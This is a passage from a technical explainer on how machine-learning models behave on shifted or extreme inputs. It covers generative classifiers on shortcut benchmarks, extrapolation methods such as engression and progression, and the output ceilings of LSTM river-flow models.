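The table gives their results. "Shifted" means accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17, in the worst region in later years for FMoW, and on the worst group for the other three. Waterbirds contains bird photographs with altered backgrounds, CelebA is the test for blond hair, and CivilComments is a test for toxic online comments, with groups based on the demographic identities the comments mention. The column for other methods shows the best of three discriminative methods designed to counter shortcuts or unbalanced data.

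| Benchmark | Familiar, standard | Familiar, generative | Shifted, standard | Shifted, other methods | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

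The generative classifier had the highest shifted accuracy on all five benchmarks, but not always because it was more robust. On Waterbirds and FMoW, it lies on the same line as the discriminative models, so its gain under shift is about what you would expect from its higher accuracy on familiar data. It is clearly above the line on CelebA and CivilComments. It may also be above the line on Camelyon17, but the results there are noisy. Its 12.5-point lead is about twice the standard deviation that Koh and colleagues found between random seeds, and the diffusion classifier results that Li and colleagues plotted come from successive stages of one training run.

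The size of the generative classifiers' advantage also depends on which classifiers they are compared with. Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers in the table from scratch to keep the comparison fair, but engineers often start from a network trained on other data. On FMoW, Koh and colleagues' standard network was pretrained on ImageNet and reached 32.3% in the worst region, which reduces the generative classifier's lead from 8.3 points to 3.5. On CivilComments, Group DRO reached 70.0% on the worst group in Koh and colleagues' tests, compared with 61.4% for the generative classifier, although Group DRO had information about the groups during training. On CelebA, pretraining on ImageNet improved a discriminative network, but it was still less robust than the generative classifier.

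The diffusion models also benefited from outside data, because they worked on images compressed by a network that had been trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple linear method fitted to each data set, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above the 32.2% of standard training, while accuracy on Camelyon17 rose to 93.8%.

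### Testing the explanation

Li and colleagues tested their explanation on CivilComments by measuring how strongly each training example influenced the network's updates. In the discriminative model, the influence of examples that fit the shortcut soon vanished, while that of the exceptions started high and then decayed. In the generative model, both groups kept a similar influence throughout training. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it because, as they note, a generative model can always raise the probability of a single text a little further. The influence would therefore have persisted whether or not the model was learning anything useful for classification.

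In a second, more informative experiment, Li and colleagues moved the class marker from the start of each text to the end, so the model learned to predict the text without knowing its class, p(x), and then to predict the class from the text, p(y | x). Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, compared with 61.4% when the marker was at the start. A model with the same architecture that learned only p(y | x) scored about the same, 35.7%. So the model had to learn how the text depends on the class to become more robust, because learning to predict the text alone was not enough.

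Model size doesn't seem to be the reason either. The diffusion network had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative image network had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks gave little or no improvement. For text, the generative classifier was smaller than the discriminative one.

### When the reliable feature is noisy

Li and colleagues also studied a simple case with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. A core feature is normally distributed around y with standard deviation σ. A shortcut feature is proportional to y in 90% of cases and to −y in the rest. About a thousand other features are pure noise.

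With σ = 0.15, the core feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, whereas logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands. With so many noise features, many boundaries separate a small training set without error. Logistic regression finds the one with the widest margin, and using the shortcut helps to widen that margin.

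With unlimited data, one can calculate LDA's weights by hand. Each feature's weight is the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature this is 2/σ², or 88.9 when σ is 0.15. If the shortcut's scale is 1, its class means are 0.8 and −0.8 and its variance is 0.36. Its weight is then 1.6/0.36 = 4.4, about 5% of the core feature's.

If σ rises to 0.6, the core feature's weight drops to 5.6 and the shortcut's weight stays at 4.4. LDA then classifies 99.9% of cases correctly when the shortcut agrees with the class, but only 63% when it does not. A classifier that ignored the shortcut would get 95.2% in both groups. Using the shortcut therefore raises overall accuracy to 96.2% but lowers accuracy for the minority of cases where the shortcut disagrees with the class.

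This is partly because LDA assumes the shortcut is normally distributed, although it takes only two values. That assumption doubles the shortcut's weight from the log 9 (about 2.2) that Bayes' rule would give it with the correct distribution.

Li and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulations. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data. LDA tended to do better when the noise features were strong, and logistic regression when they were weak. In some cases between these extremes, logistic regression did better on familiar data and LDA did better under shift, as on CelebA and CivilComments. A generative classifier favours features that vary little within a class, but whether those features stay predictive under shift depends on the data.

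### Corrupted images and computing costs

An earlier test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, found no such advantage. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues trained flow models with a weight, β, that sets how much training emphasizes classification over modelling the images. They compared these models with a ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network, on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise.

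On a standard corruption score, where lower is better, the ResNet-50 scored 78.2 and the flow models scored between 83.1 and 98.5, with the most generative doing worst. The flow models were also less accurate on clean images (67.3% to 76.3%, against 77.4% for the ResNet-50), but the ResNet-50 still did better on a second score that measures the loss of accuracy relative to clean images.

The flow models were better calibrated. Among predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, the most generative model was wrong 3.9 times as often as its confidence implied, compared with 6.8 times for the ResNet-50. The flow models also became more uncertain on corrupted images, and the density they assigned to an image could be used to detect some corruptions but not others. A user who can pass doubtful images to a person might prefer such a model despite its lower accuracy.

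The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Blur and fog damage the useful features themselves, so avoiding shortcuts may not help a classifier handle them. The training also differed. Mackowiak and colleagues combined a term for p(x) with one for p(y | x), because flow models trained only to model images classify them poorly. In Li and colleagues' text experiment, adding p(x) to discriminative training did not help either. The two methods are only loosely comparable, since a flow model derives both terms from the same class distributions, but the text result is a reason to doubt that every model with a generative component will be robust.

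The amount of computation is a more practical obstacle. Mackowiak and colleagues' model needs about twice the computation of a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues' diffusion classifier runs its network 100 times for each class, so a two-class problem takes 200 runs per image. With FMoW's 62 classes, they used 100 runs per class and another 400 for each of the five leading classes, or 8,200 in total. An ordinary classifier needs one run of a much smaller network. Li and colleagues call this much computation impractical at present, although training takes only about three days on a single graphics processor. The text classifier needs only one run per class.

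### Rare groups and distant inputs

The Camelyon17 test set has 85,054 images, but they come from ten slides at one hospital, so more images from those slides would not show how accuracy varies between hospitals. If 1% of hospitals used a stain that makes the classifier fail, a test would need 299 randomly chosen hospitals to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A test can instead target a particular kind of rare case by holding it out of the training data, but only if someone has thought of that kind of case and has examples.

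Averages can also hide rare failures within a group. If one image in 1,000 shows an unusual tumour and the classifier misses all of them, average accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the difference between random seeds on Camelyon17. Worst-group accuracy helps when someone has identified the group in advance and collected enough labelled examples, but it is still an average within that group. The 32.3% for Africa covers the whole continent and 62 types of land use, and it counts every error the same, whatever the consequences.

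Most of these benchmarks also have no measure of how far a test image is from the training data, though in FMoW time provides a rough one. Average accuracy was 53.0% over the whole test period but 48.1% on images from 2017, the last year that Koh and colleagues report separately. They found that accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp drop when a new satellite sensor came into use. But the last test images were taken only about five years after the training data ends, which is too short a time to show whether accuracy would level off or keep falling.

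## Predicting from inputs larger than any in the sample

When the input is a single number, its distance from the training data is easy to measure. The grid operator, whose records stop at 38 °C, will find it harder to justify choosing one prediction at 43 °C over another.

### Flat and straight-line predictions

A regression tree splits the temperature scale at several cut-offs and predicts the average demand of the training days in each interval. Every cut-off lies between two training temperatures, so 39, 43 and 60 °C all fall into the last interval and get the same prediction. A random forest averages many such trees, so its prediction is also constant beyond the data. If demand rises with temperature, its prediction there is usually below the demand on the hottest training day, because the last interval of most trees includes some cooler days.

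Some modellers deliberately hold the prediction constant for inputs above the largest training value. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, note that insurance and fire-risk models based on climate variables often do this or leave such cases out altogether. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, say that keeping predictions within the range of observed outcomes can be useful.

A ReLU network continues in a straight line instead, as Hein and colleagues' proof implies, but the training data may contain little information about its slope. In a network with one hidden layer, a unit that switches on only above 39 °C outputs zero on every training day. Small changes to its weights don't affect the training error, so training leaves them at their random starting values, which then determine how much the unit contributes to the slope at 43 °C.

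Even if the last bend lies inside the data, very few days may determine the slope beyond it. Suppose the bend is at 37 °C, where average demand is well known, and only three training days were hotter, at 37.2, 37.5 and 38 °C. If demand typically varies by 0.3 gigawatts around its average, the standard error of the slope is

0.3 / √(0.2² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 0.26 gigawatts per degree.

At 43 °C, six degrees past the bend, the prediction has a standard error of about 1.6 gigawatts, even if the true relationship is a straight line.

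Shen and Meinshausen trained neural networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the quarter of the data with the lowest input values. The networks had three to nine layers, with ten random starts for each design. Their predictions were similar within the training range but spread out in all directions beyond it, and the spread grew with the number of layers. A user could treat a wide spread as a warning, but it doesn't show which network is right.

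### Learning from noise in the input

Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, relies on the assumption that noise is added to the input before the function f is applied. Its model is Y = f(X + η), where η is random noise, while the usual regression model is Y = f(X) + η. The assumption might be reasonable if X is the temperature at a central weather station and the temperature where people live differs from it by a random amount.

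Suppose f(x) = x², the training inputs run from 2 to 5, and noise uniform between −2 and 2 is added to each input before f is applied. At x = 5 the outcomes range from 3² = 9 to 7² = 49, so the data contain values of f at inputs up to 7. To use these values, one needs to know how much noise goes with each outcome, which can be worked out from data inside the range. At x = 3, 90% of outcomes are below 21.2. The median outcome reaches 21.2 at x = 4.6, so the 90% quantile of the noise must be 4.6 − 3 = 1.6. At x = 5, 90% of outcomes are below 43.6. Hence f(5 + 1.6) = f(6.6) = 43.6, which is also the median outcome at an input of 6.6.

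With the usual model, the outcomes at x = 5 would scatter around 25 and reveal nothing about f(6). Ordinary training would also waste the information, because it estimates only a mean or a single quantile at each input. Engression trains a network g(x, ε) that takes the input and a random number ε and returns a simulated outcome. It minimizes

E|Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ E|g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|,

where ε and ε′ are independent. The first term is small when simulated outcomes are close to the observed ones, and the second favours simulated outcomes that differ from each other. Together they form a proper score, so the true distribution of outcomes gives the lowest expected loss.

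Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, engression recovers f up to the largest training input plus the largest noise value, which is 7 in the example. Larger noise therefore allows predictions further from the data. The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric and is added to the input before f is applied, and that f is smooth, nonlinear and either always rising or always falling.

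The guarantee extends less far for other features of the outcome. The 90% quantile at x is f(x + 1.6), so it is known only up to x = 5.4. The mean depends on f over the whole range of the noise, so it is exactly determined only up to x = 5, though the uncertainty beyond that grows slowly at first. If the slope of f never exceeds L, two least-squares fits that agree on all the data can differ by as much as L at x = 6, while the means from two such engression fits can differ by at most L/8.

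If the noise is added after f, engression loses this advantage. Shen and Meinshausen analysed a quadratic curve with training data at only two inputs and found that engression approaches the straight line through the curve at those inputs. For f(x) = x² + x and inputs of 2 and 5, the line is 8x − 10, which gives 46 at x = 7 instead of the true value of 56. Shen and Meinshausen call this a useful fallback. It does give a definite prediction, but nothing in that prediction shows that the assumption about the noise has failed.

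A user with data at many inputs can check the assumption inside the training range. If the 90% quantile of the noise is 1.6, the 90% quantile of the outcome at input 2.5 should equal its median at input 4.1, and similar matches should hold elsewhere in the range. If noise were added after f, these matches would generally fail unless f is a straight line. The check can't show that the same noise model holds for inputs above 5.

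### Tests of engression

Shen and Meinshausen first simulated data from four curves for which the assumption holds. The training inputs went up to 2, and the noise rarely exceeded about 2. The estimated medians were almost exactly right up to x = 4 and then began to drift from the true values, as the theory predicts.

They also used 30 pairs of variables from real data sets in fields such as climate science, biology and public health. Predicting each variable from the other gave 59 tasks, since one variable served only as an outcome. For each task, they split the data at each of five quantiles of the input, from 30% to 70%, and trained on each part in turn while testing on the other. This gave 590 comparisons, all with test inputs outside the training range.

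The table shows how often each method's squared error was well above that of the best method in the same comparison. The neural networks' settings were chosen by cross-validation within the training range.

| Method | Over 10% worse than the best | Over 30% worse | Over 100% worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engression | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Network, absolute error | 44% | 22% | 9% |
| Network, squared error | 56% | 41% | 25% |
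| Linear regression | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| Linear quantile regression | 61% | 38% | 13% |
| Quantile regression forest | 83% | 62% | 28% |

Engression was clearly the most reliable method. Its success did not depend on its assumption holding exactly, because the assumption generally fails in at least one direction when the two variables swap roles. Linear regression was less likely to do very badly than a network trained on squared error. Shen and Meinshausen suggest this may be because many of the real relationships were nearly linear outside the training range.

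These tests differ from the operator's problem because the hidden inputs made up 30% to 70% of each data set, so most of them were ordinary values that the experimenters had withheld. Relationships may be less regular among real extremes. The 590 comparisons also come from only 30 pairs of variables, so they are far from independent.

### Limits on the derivatives

A modeller who knows nothing about the noise can still assume a limit on how sharply f changes. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) assume that the derivatives of f of a chosen order are no more extreme outside the data than inside. This assumption gives a range for f(x) instead of a single value.

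Suppose average demand is 20 gigawatts at 38 °C, and its slope within the data is always between 0 and 0.5 gigawatts per degree. If the same limits hold up to 43 °C, average demand there is between 20 and 22.5 gigawatts. A random forest's flat prediction is close to the lower end of this range, so it amounts to assuming the smallest slope in the data.

One could limit the second derivative instead. If the slope at 38 °C is 0.4 and the second derivative stays between −0.05 and 0.05, Taylor's theorem gives

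f(43) = 20 + 0.4 × 5 ± 0.05 × 5²/2,

or about 21.4 to 22.6 gigawatts. This range is half as wide as the one from the slope, but its width grows with the square of the distance. At 48 °C both ranges are 5 gigawatts wide, and at higher temperatures the range from the second derivative is the wider one.

Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that matches f on the data and obeys the limits lies within these bounds. When the possible inputs form a closed, bounded set, functions that obey the limits come arbitrarily close to the bounds, so the assumption doesn't justify narrower ones. At inputs covered by the data, the upper and lower bounds coincide, so the method leaves ordinary predictions unchanged.

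The bounds can fail badly if the user chooses the wrong order. One of Shen and Meinshausen's simulated curves was f(x) = x³/3, with training inputs between −2 and 2. The table shows what different rules give for this curve if f is known exactly within that range.

| Rule | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 9.0 | 21.3 |
| Flat from the edge | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Straight line from the edge | 6.7 | 10.7 |
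| First-derivative bounds | 2.7 to 6.7 | 2.7 to 10.7 |
| Second-derivative bounds | 4.7 to 8.7 | 2.7 to 18.7 |
| Third-derivative bounds | 9.0 | 21.3 |

The bounds based on the first and second derivatives exclude the true value because the curve keeps getting steeper and more sharply bent outside the data. Its third derivative is constant, so the bounds based on it are exact. Knowing f within the training range doesn't tell the user which order of derivative will give correct bounds outside it. Third derivatives are also very hard to estimate from noisy data near the edge of the range, where an error affects the prediction most.

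The bounds apply to the conditional mean or a conditional quantile, not to individual outcomes. An operator who needs enough capacity for 43 °C must also allow for the variation of demand around its average.

### Transforming both variables

Buriticá and Engelke transform the data so that the relationship in the tail becomes simpler. Their method, progression, replaces each value by a measure of how rare it is. A value above the median that is exceeded with probability p becomes log(1/(2p)), so a 1-in-100 value becomes 3.9 and a 1-in-10,000 value becomes 8.5. The transformed variable follows a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides. Applying the transformation to both variables gives X* and Y*, and the central assumption is that, for large x*,

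median(Y* | X* = x*) ≈ a x* + b (x*)^β,

with a between −1 and 1 and β at least 0 and less than 1. Because β is hard to estimate from a few extreme observations, Buriticá and Engelke set it to 0 in practice, which leaves a straight line.

The reason this might work is clearest when there is no noise and f always increases. An input exceeded with probability p then produces an outcome exceeded with the same probability, so y* = x* whatever the shape of f. Light-tailed noise makes little difference if the signal f(X) has a heavy tail. But if X and the noise are both normal with equal variances and Y = X + η, the slope a falls from 1 to 1/2.

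Suppose an input exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1, and the outcome is x² plus some light-tailed noise. The largest of 1,000 inputs is typically around 32, and the user wants a prediction at 100. The method fits a GPD to the largest inputs and estimates that an input exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 10,000, so 100 becomes 8.5 on the Laplace scale. The fitted line gives 8.5 for the outcome too. A second GPD, fitted to the largest outcomes, converts this back to 10,000, the value that outcomes exceed with probability 1 in 10,000. This is the correct answer, 100², although the user never specified that f was a square.

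The prediction depends heavily on the two fitted tails. If the user extrapolates from the top 1% of outcomes and estimates a shape of 0.9 instead of the correct 1, with the scale reduced in proportion, the prediction drops from 10,000 to about 6,300.

Buriticá and Engelke prove that, for inputs up to an extrapolation limit, the relative error of an idealized version with known tail parameters goes to zero as the threshold for the tail rises. Under the weakest conditions, the chance of exceeding the limit is a fixed fraction of the chance of exceeding the threshold. For example, the limit could be a 1-in-10,000 value when the threshold is a 1-in-100 value. Stronger conditions on the tails extend the limit, sometimes to infinity. A small relative error can still be a large absolute error, since 2% of 10,000 is 200.

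The noise must not have a much heavier tail than the signal. Suppose the input has an exponential tail, the median outcome equals the input, and the chance that the noise exceeds y falls as 1/y². For large inputs, the transformed median then rises only as the logarithm of x*. If the tails have their limiting form, the straight line tangent to this curve at x = 7 would give medians of about 19 at x = 14 and 52 at x = 21, when the true medians are 14 and 21.

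Progression may also be a poor choice for the grid operator. The theorem requires that neither variable has an upper limit, which is doubtful for both temperature and demand. For most of the models that Buriticá and Engelke study, f must also grow roughly like a power of x. Demand that levels off once every air conditioner is running doesn't meet this condition.

Buriticá and Engelke combine progression with a random forest. The forest sets each training point's weight in a local straight-line fit on the Laplace scale. Beyond the largest input, the weights stop changing, so the prediction continues along a fixed line on that scale instead of staying flat. Buriticá and Engelke report that this method did better than an ordinary forest in simulations with shifted inputs. When there are several inputs, they apply the method to each separately and add the results, which rules out interactions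 between inputs.

### Several inputs and the direction of an extreme

Regular variation provides a way to extrapolate with several inputs that may interact. Let A be a region of the input space that stays away from the origin, and let tA be the same region enlarged t times. The inputs X are regularly varying if

b(t) P(X ∈ tA) → μ(A) as t grows,

where b(t) grows roughly as a power t^α and the limit μ satisfies μ(tA) = t^(−α) μ(A). If α is 1, enlarging a distant region tenfold makes it about ten times less likely to contain an input.

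Each input has a size and a direction. If size is the sum of the components, (30, 10) has size 40 and (300, 100) has size 400, and both have direction (0.75, 0.25). Regular variation implies that size and direction become independent in the tail, so a very large input is no more likely to point in a given direction than a moderately large one.

Now suppose there are two classes, both regularly varying with the same α, and that neither class takes over completely among the largest inputs. In the limit, the density of class c at size r and direction θ is proportional to r^(−α−1) φ_c(θ). The factor that contains r is the same for both classes, so it cancels in Bayes' rule:

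P(Y = 1 | x) → p φ₁(θ) / (p φ₁(θ) + (1 − p) φ₀(θ)),

where p is the share of class 1 among extreme inputs. If the classes are equally common there and class 1 is three times as likely to produce the direction (0.75, 0.25), the probability of class 1 approaches 75% along that direction. The best classifier in the tail gives (30, 10) and (300, 100) the same label, provided both are far enough out. Clémençon and Sabourin (2026), in *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails*, a survey of this work, credit the theorem to Jalalzai and colleagues (2018).

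The theorem explains why the probability returned to 50% for the two Cauchy classes with equal scales. With a single measurement, an extreme input can lie only to the left or the right, and both classes are equally likely to produce one on either side.

If one class has a heavier tail than the other, that class makes up nearly all of the largest inputs, and classifying them becomes trivial. The theorem also doesn't apply if the label depends on a fixed level, such as whether two loads together exceed a capacity of 200. In that case, loads of (30, 10) and (300, 100) should get different labels.

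The method is better suited to questions about proportions. Clémençon and Sabourin describe a user who observes some components of a heavy-tailed vector and must predict whether a missing component is also large. For example, given two insurers' losses, the user might predict whether a third insurer's loss makes up at least a third of the combined total. This problem satisfies the method's assumptions under standard conditions on the joint distribution.

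*On Regression in Extreme Regions* (Clémençon, Huet and Sabourin, 2024) extends the method to numerical outcomes. It assumes the outcome is bounded, so the outcome cannot grow without limit as the input grows. A single positive input has only one direction, so the prediction is the same for every extreme value, much like that of a random forest.

An unbounded outcome Z can sometimes be rescaled into a bounded one first. Engelke and colleagues note that the method applies when the rescaling is suitable and Z is regularly varying together with X. If the user predicts that the third loss will be 20% of the total, the implied loss is a quarter of the other two combined. This gives 10 for the input (30, 10) and 100 for (300, 100), so the final prediction grows in proportion to the input.

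### Training on the k largest inputs

Errors on extreme inputs, like those on rare tumours, barely change a classifier's average error, so ordinary training gives them little weight. Jalalzai and colleagues therefore use the tail risk,

R_t(g) = P(g(X) ≠ Y | ‖X‖ > t),

which is the error rate among inputs whose size ‖X‖ exceeds t, and study its limit as t grows.

The training procedure sorts the n training inputs by size, keeps the k largest, divides each by its size, and fits a classifier to the resulting directions. For numerical outcomes, Clémençon and colleagues follow the same steps but fit a model that minimizes squared error. Any standard fitting method works for the last step. Dividing by size puts every extreme input, including future ones, in the same bounded set, where the training examples are much closer together.

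If the components have different units or tails, the user can first replace each value by 1/p, where p is the probability of exceeding it. The input (300, 100) then means a 1-in-300 value of the first component and a 1-in-100 value of the second. Users usually estimate p from ranks, but ranks alone give every new record in a component the same value. Telling new records apart requires a fitted tail, such as the GPD.

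The error bounds depend on k, the number of extreme inputs used for fitting, instead of the sample size n. Jalalzai and colleagues show that the tail risk of the fitted classifier exceeds that of the best direction-only classifier in its class by an amount of order √(V/k), where V measures the flexibility of the class. With a million observations and k = 1,000, 1/√k is about 3%, compared with 0.1% for 1/√n. A larger k reduces this error but includes less extreme inputs, for which direction alone may not be enough.

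The bound applies to inputs larger than roughly the kth largest training input. Most of these are only slightly larger, so the predictions for a few very distant inputs could all be wrong without much effect on the tail risk. For predictions far beyond the sample, the user has to rely on the assumption of regular variation. The bound for rank-transformed inputs also leaves out directions close to the axes, where one component is extreme and the others are not.

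### Checking the tail assumption

A natural objection is that nobody can verify how a distribution behaves at infinity, and Clémençon and colleagues partly agree. They considered assuming that the inputs are regularly varying for each possible value of the outcome, but rejected this because it is hard to verify in practice and even in theoretical examples. They use a condition on the joint distribution instead and show that several models satisfy it. Buriticá and Engelke call their own assumption "surprisingly mild" because it holds for many common combinations of signal and noise.

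These replies show that the assumptions are not unusual, but a particular data set may still violate them, or approach the limit only at sizes far beyond the sample. A user can check by comparing a direction-only classifier's error rates on moderately large and very large inputs. If k is 1,000 and the error rate is 25%, the error rate among the largest 100 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the check would detect only a large increase in error.

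Theory offers little more help here. Clémençon and Sabourin describe bounds by Aghbalou and colleagues on how far cross-validation can misjudge the error rate in the tail. One of these bounds holds with probability 1 − 15δ and includes the term 20√(2 log(1/δ)/k), where k is the expected number of extreme observations. With δ = 0.01 and k = 1,000, this term alone is 1.9, although two error rates can't differ by more than 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1.5 million extreme observations. Clémençon and Sabourin call such results "sanity-check guarantees". Cross-validation may be much more accurate than the bound guarantees, but it still tests a model only on input sizes that occur in the data.

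### Inputs without a natural size

Losses and rainfall totals have an obvious size, but many inputs to machine learning models do not. Pixel values have a maximum, and doubling the brightness of a photograph of a dog doesn't make the dog more unusual. Words have no numerical size until a model turns them into vectors, and a vector's length need not indicate how unusual the text is.

Jalalzai and colleagues (2020) responded by constructing a representation in which size does have the required properties. As Clémençon and Sabourin describe it, the method trains a network to transform the vectors produced by BERT, an older language model. Another network is trained to distinguish the transformed vectors from draws from a chosen heavy-tailed distribution, while the transforming network is trained to make this difficult. The training objective also includes the errors of two classifiers, one for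 large vectors and one for the rest.

Clémençon and Sabourin report that this method classified Amazon and Yelp reviews more accurately than the baselines, particularly in the tail. Jalalzai and colleagues also generated new reviews by enlarging a review's vector and converting the result back into text, keeping the original label. Adding these reviews to the training data improved classification. If enlarging the vectors had often changed the sentiment, the wrong labels would probably have reduced accuracy, so the improvement is some evidence that a vector's direction carries the sentiment in this representation.

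The tail assumption still holds partly because the method is designed to make it hold. The second network learns from its training data which reviews get large vectors, so it could give an unfamiliar kind of review a vector of ordinary size. The theory for extreme inputs wouldn't apply to that review.

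## River floods larger than those in the training record

Rainfall and river flow, unlike text, have a natural size, and the most dangerous floods are often larger than any on record. Hydrologists predict a river's flow from the weather over its catchment, the area that drains into it. They often express the flow as a depth of water over the whole catchment, in millimetres per day, so they can compare it directly with rainfall. If 100 mm of rain falls and 60 mm of it runs off into the river, the runoff coefficient is 60%.

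Conceptual models treat the catchment as a few connected stores of water, such as snow, soil and groundwater. Process-based models simulate the physics in more detail. Many hydrologists now use a long short-term memory network (LSTM) instead. It typically takes the past year's daily weather and fixed facts about the catchment, such as slope and soil, and predicts the river's flow on the last day.

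### The LSTM's ceiling

An LSTM stores information in numbers called cell states, which it updates for each day in the sequence. For a single cell state c, the update is

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ.

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the new signal g lies between −1 and 1. All three depend on the day's weather and the previous day's hidden values. If f stays close to 1, the cell can carry information, such as how much snow has built up, for months. Each cell produces a hidden value, hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ), where the output gate o is also between 0 and 1. Since tanh levels off at −1 and 1, every hidden value lies between −1 and 1.

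The predicted flow is a constant plus a weighted sum of the hidden values, b + Σ wᵢhᵢ. No term in the sum can exceed the size of its weight, so

predicted flow < b + Σ |wᵢ|.

Training fixes the weights, and after that no amount of rain can raise the prediction above this ceiling. Suppose a network has three hidden values with weights of 30, −20 and 10 mm per day, and b is 5, so its ceiling is 65 mm per day. If a severe storm produces hidden values of 0.9, −0.8 and 0.5, the prediction is 5 + 27 + 16 + 5 = 53 mm per day. A storm ten times as heavy could raise the prediction by at most another 12 mm per day.

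Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, derive this ceiling and show how much it depends on the training data. They trained one network on all 531 US catchments and separate networks for each catchment. Over ten test years, 10 observed daily flows exceeded the joint network's ceiling, while more than 6,000, or about 12 per river, exceeded the ceilings of the separate networks. Training on rivers with larger floods leads to larger weights, which raise the ceiling for every river.

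Kratzert and colleagues also surveyed 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 that trained LSTMs to predict river flow, and 122 of them used data from single catchments. Many published networks therefore probably cannot predict flows as high as those in ordinary large floods.

### Training without the flood years

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested whether LSTMs fail on floods larger than those in their training data. For each of 498 US catchments, they fitted a distribution to the yearly peak flows and used it to estimate each peak's return period. A flood with a five-year return period has a 20% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. They trained the LSTMs on years whose peak had a return period of five years or less, and tested them on years with larger floods.

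They compared an ordinary LSTM with a water-conserving version, the conceptual Sacramento model, and the process-based US National Water Model. The table gives medians over the catchments. Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the river's average flow.

| Model | Large floods left out of fitting? | Efficiency | Bias in the highest 2% of flows |
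|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Yes | 0.81 | −17% |
| Water-conserving LSTM | Yes | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento | Yes | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | No | 0.67 | −20% |

All four models underestimated high flows, but the LSTM underestimated them the least. It also had the smallest average error for yearly peaks, except for floods with return periods of 25 to 100 years, where the National Water Model did slightly better. That model had an advantage because government hydrologists had fitted it to data from 2009 to 2013 without leaving out the floods.

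These results are good evidence that LSTMs do not become less reliable than traditional models as soon as a river exceeds its own record. They are weaker evidence about floods larger than any in the whole training set, because the network was trained on all 498 catchments at once, and a 50-year flood in a dry catchment may be no deeper than an ordinary flood in a wet one. Frame and colleagues fitted the Sacramento model separately to each catchment, so it had no data from other rivers.

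In the water-conserving network, each day's rain must either stay in a cell or leave it. The predicted flow is the water that leaves every cell except one, which accounts for losses such as evaporation, so the prediction can keep rising with the rain. This network still underestimated high flows by more than the ordinary LSTM did, so the ceiling was probably not the main cause of the underestimates in this test.

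### Adding rain beyond the record

In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) kept the floods in the training data and increased the rain instead. They trained five LSTMs, each with 64 hidden values, on Swiss catchments. They then picked 201 very wet days in 25 catchments and replaced the recorded rain with the amounts that the Swiss weather service expects once in 50, 100 or 300 years. They put this rain either on one day or evenly over three or five days.

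The networks' average ceiling was 73 mm per day, although the training data included a flood of 183 mm per day in August 2005. The highest prediction was 60 mm per day, for a day with 304 mm of rain. Baste and colleagues also tested inputs of 1,000 mm of rain a day for three and five days, far more than is realistic, and the predictions still did not exceed 60 mm per day.

The LSTMs' predictions flattened well before that point. In the three one-day storms with the strongest response, the 300-year rainfall was on average 39% higher than the 50-year rainfall, but the LSTMs' predicted flow was only 6% higher. A hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conceptual model, predicted a 51% increase. The gap between the models was smaller across the strongest one-day storm in each of the 25 catchments, where rainfall rose by 43%, the LSTMs' predicted flow by 25% and the hybrid's by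 48%. Hydrologists generally expect the runoff coefficient to rise in larger storms, because saturated ground absorbs less water, but in the LSTMs' predictions it fell.

The update equation helps explain why one-day storms produced predictions below the ceiling. The product iₜgₜ is always less than 1 in magnitude, so a cell state that starts at 0 cannot pass 1 in a single day, and tanh(1) is only 0.76. A second day of rain could bring the state close to 2, where tanh is 0.96. Baste and colleagues found that more cells approached their limits in three-day storms. In most one-day storms, the input gate kept the extra signal out of the cells or the forget gate discarded most of the earlier information.

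Larger networks and more varied data raised the ceiling, but the highest predictions in the experiments rose less than the ceiling did. All flows in the table are in millimetres per day.

| Hidden values | Training data | Largest observed flow | Ceiling | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
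| 256 | Swiss and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Baste and colleagues also added a penalty for the largest errors during training. This raised the ceiling of the small Swiss network from 73 to 110, but its prediction for the 304 mm storm rose only from 60 to 63. When they replaced tanh with a function that has no upper limit, training became unstable.

Part of the explanation may be that the model had few such large flows to learn from. Only 66 daily flows in the Swiss training data, about 0.01% of the total, exceeded 73 mm per day. Training with squared error also pushes predictions toward the average flow for the given inputs. Rain gauges can miss a local downpour, so days with the same recorded rain may have very different flows, and their average is lower than the largest of them. A highest prediction below 183 mm per day is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The hybrid never predicted more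 than 144 mm per day either.

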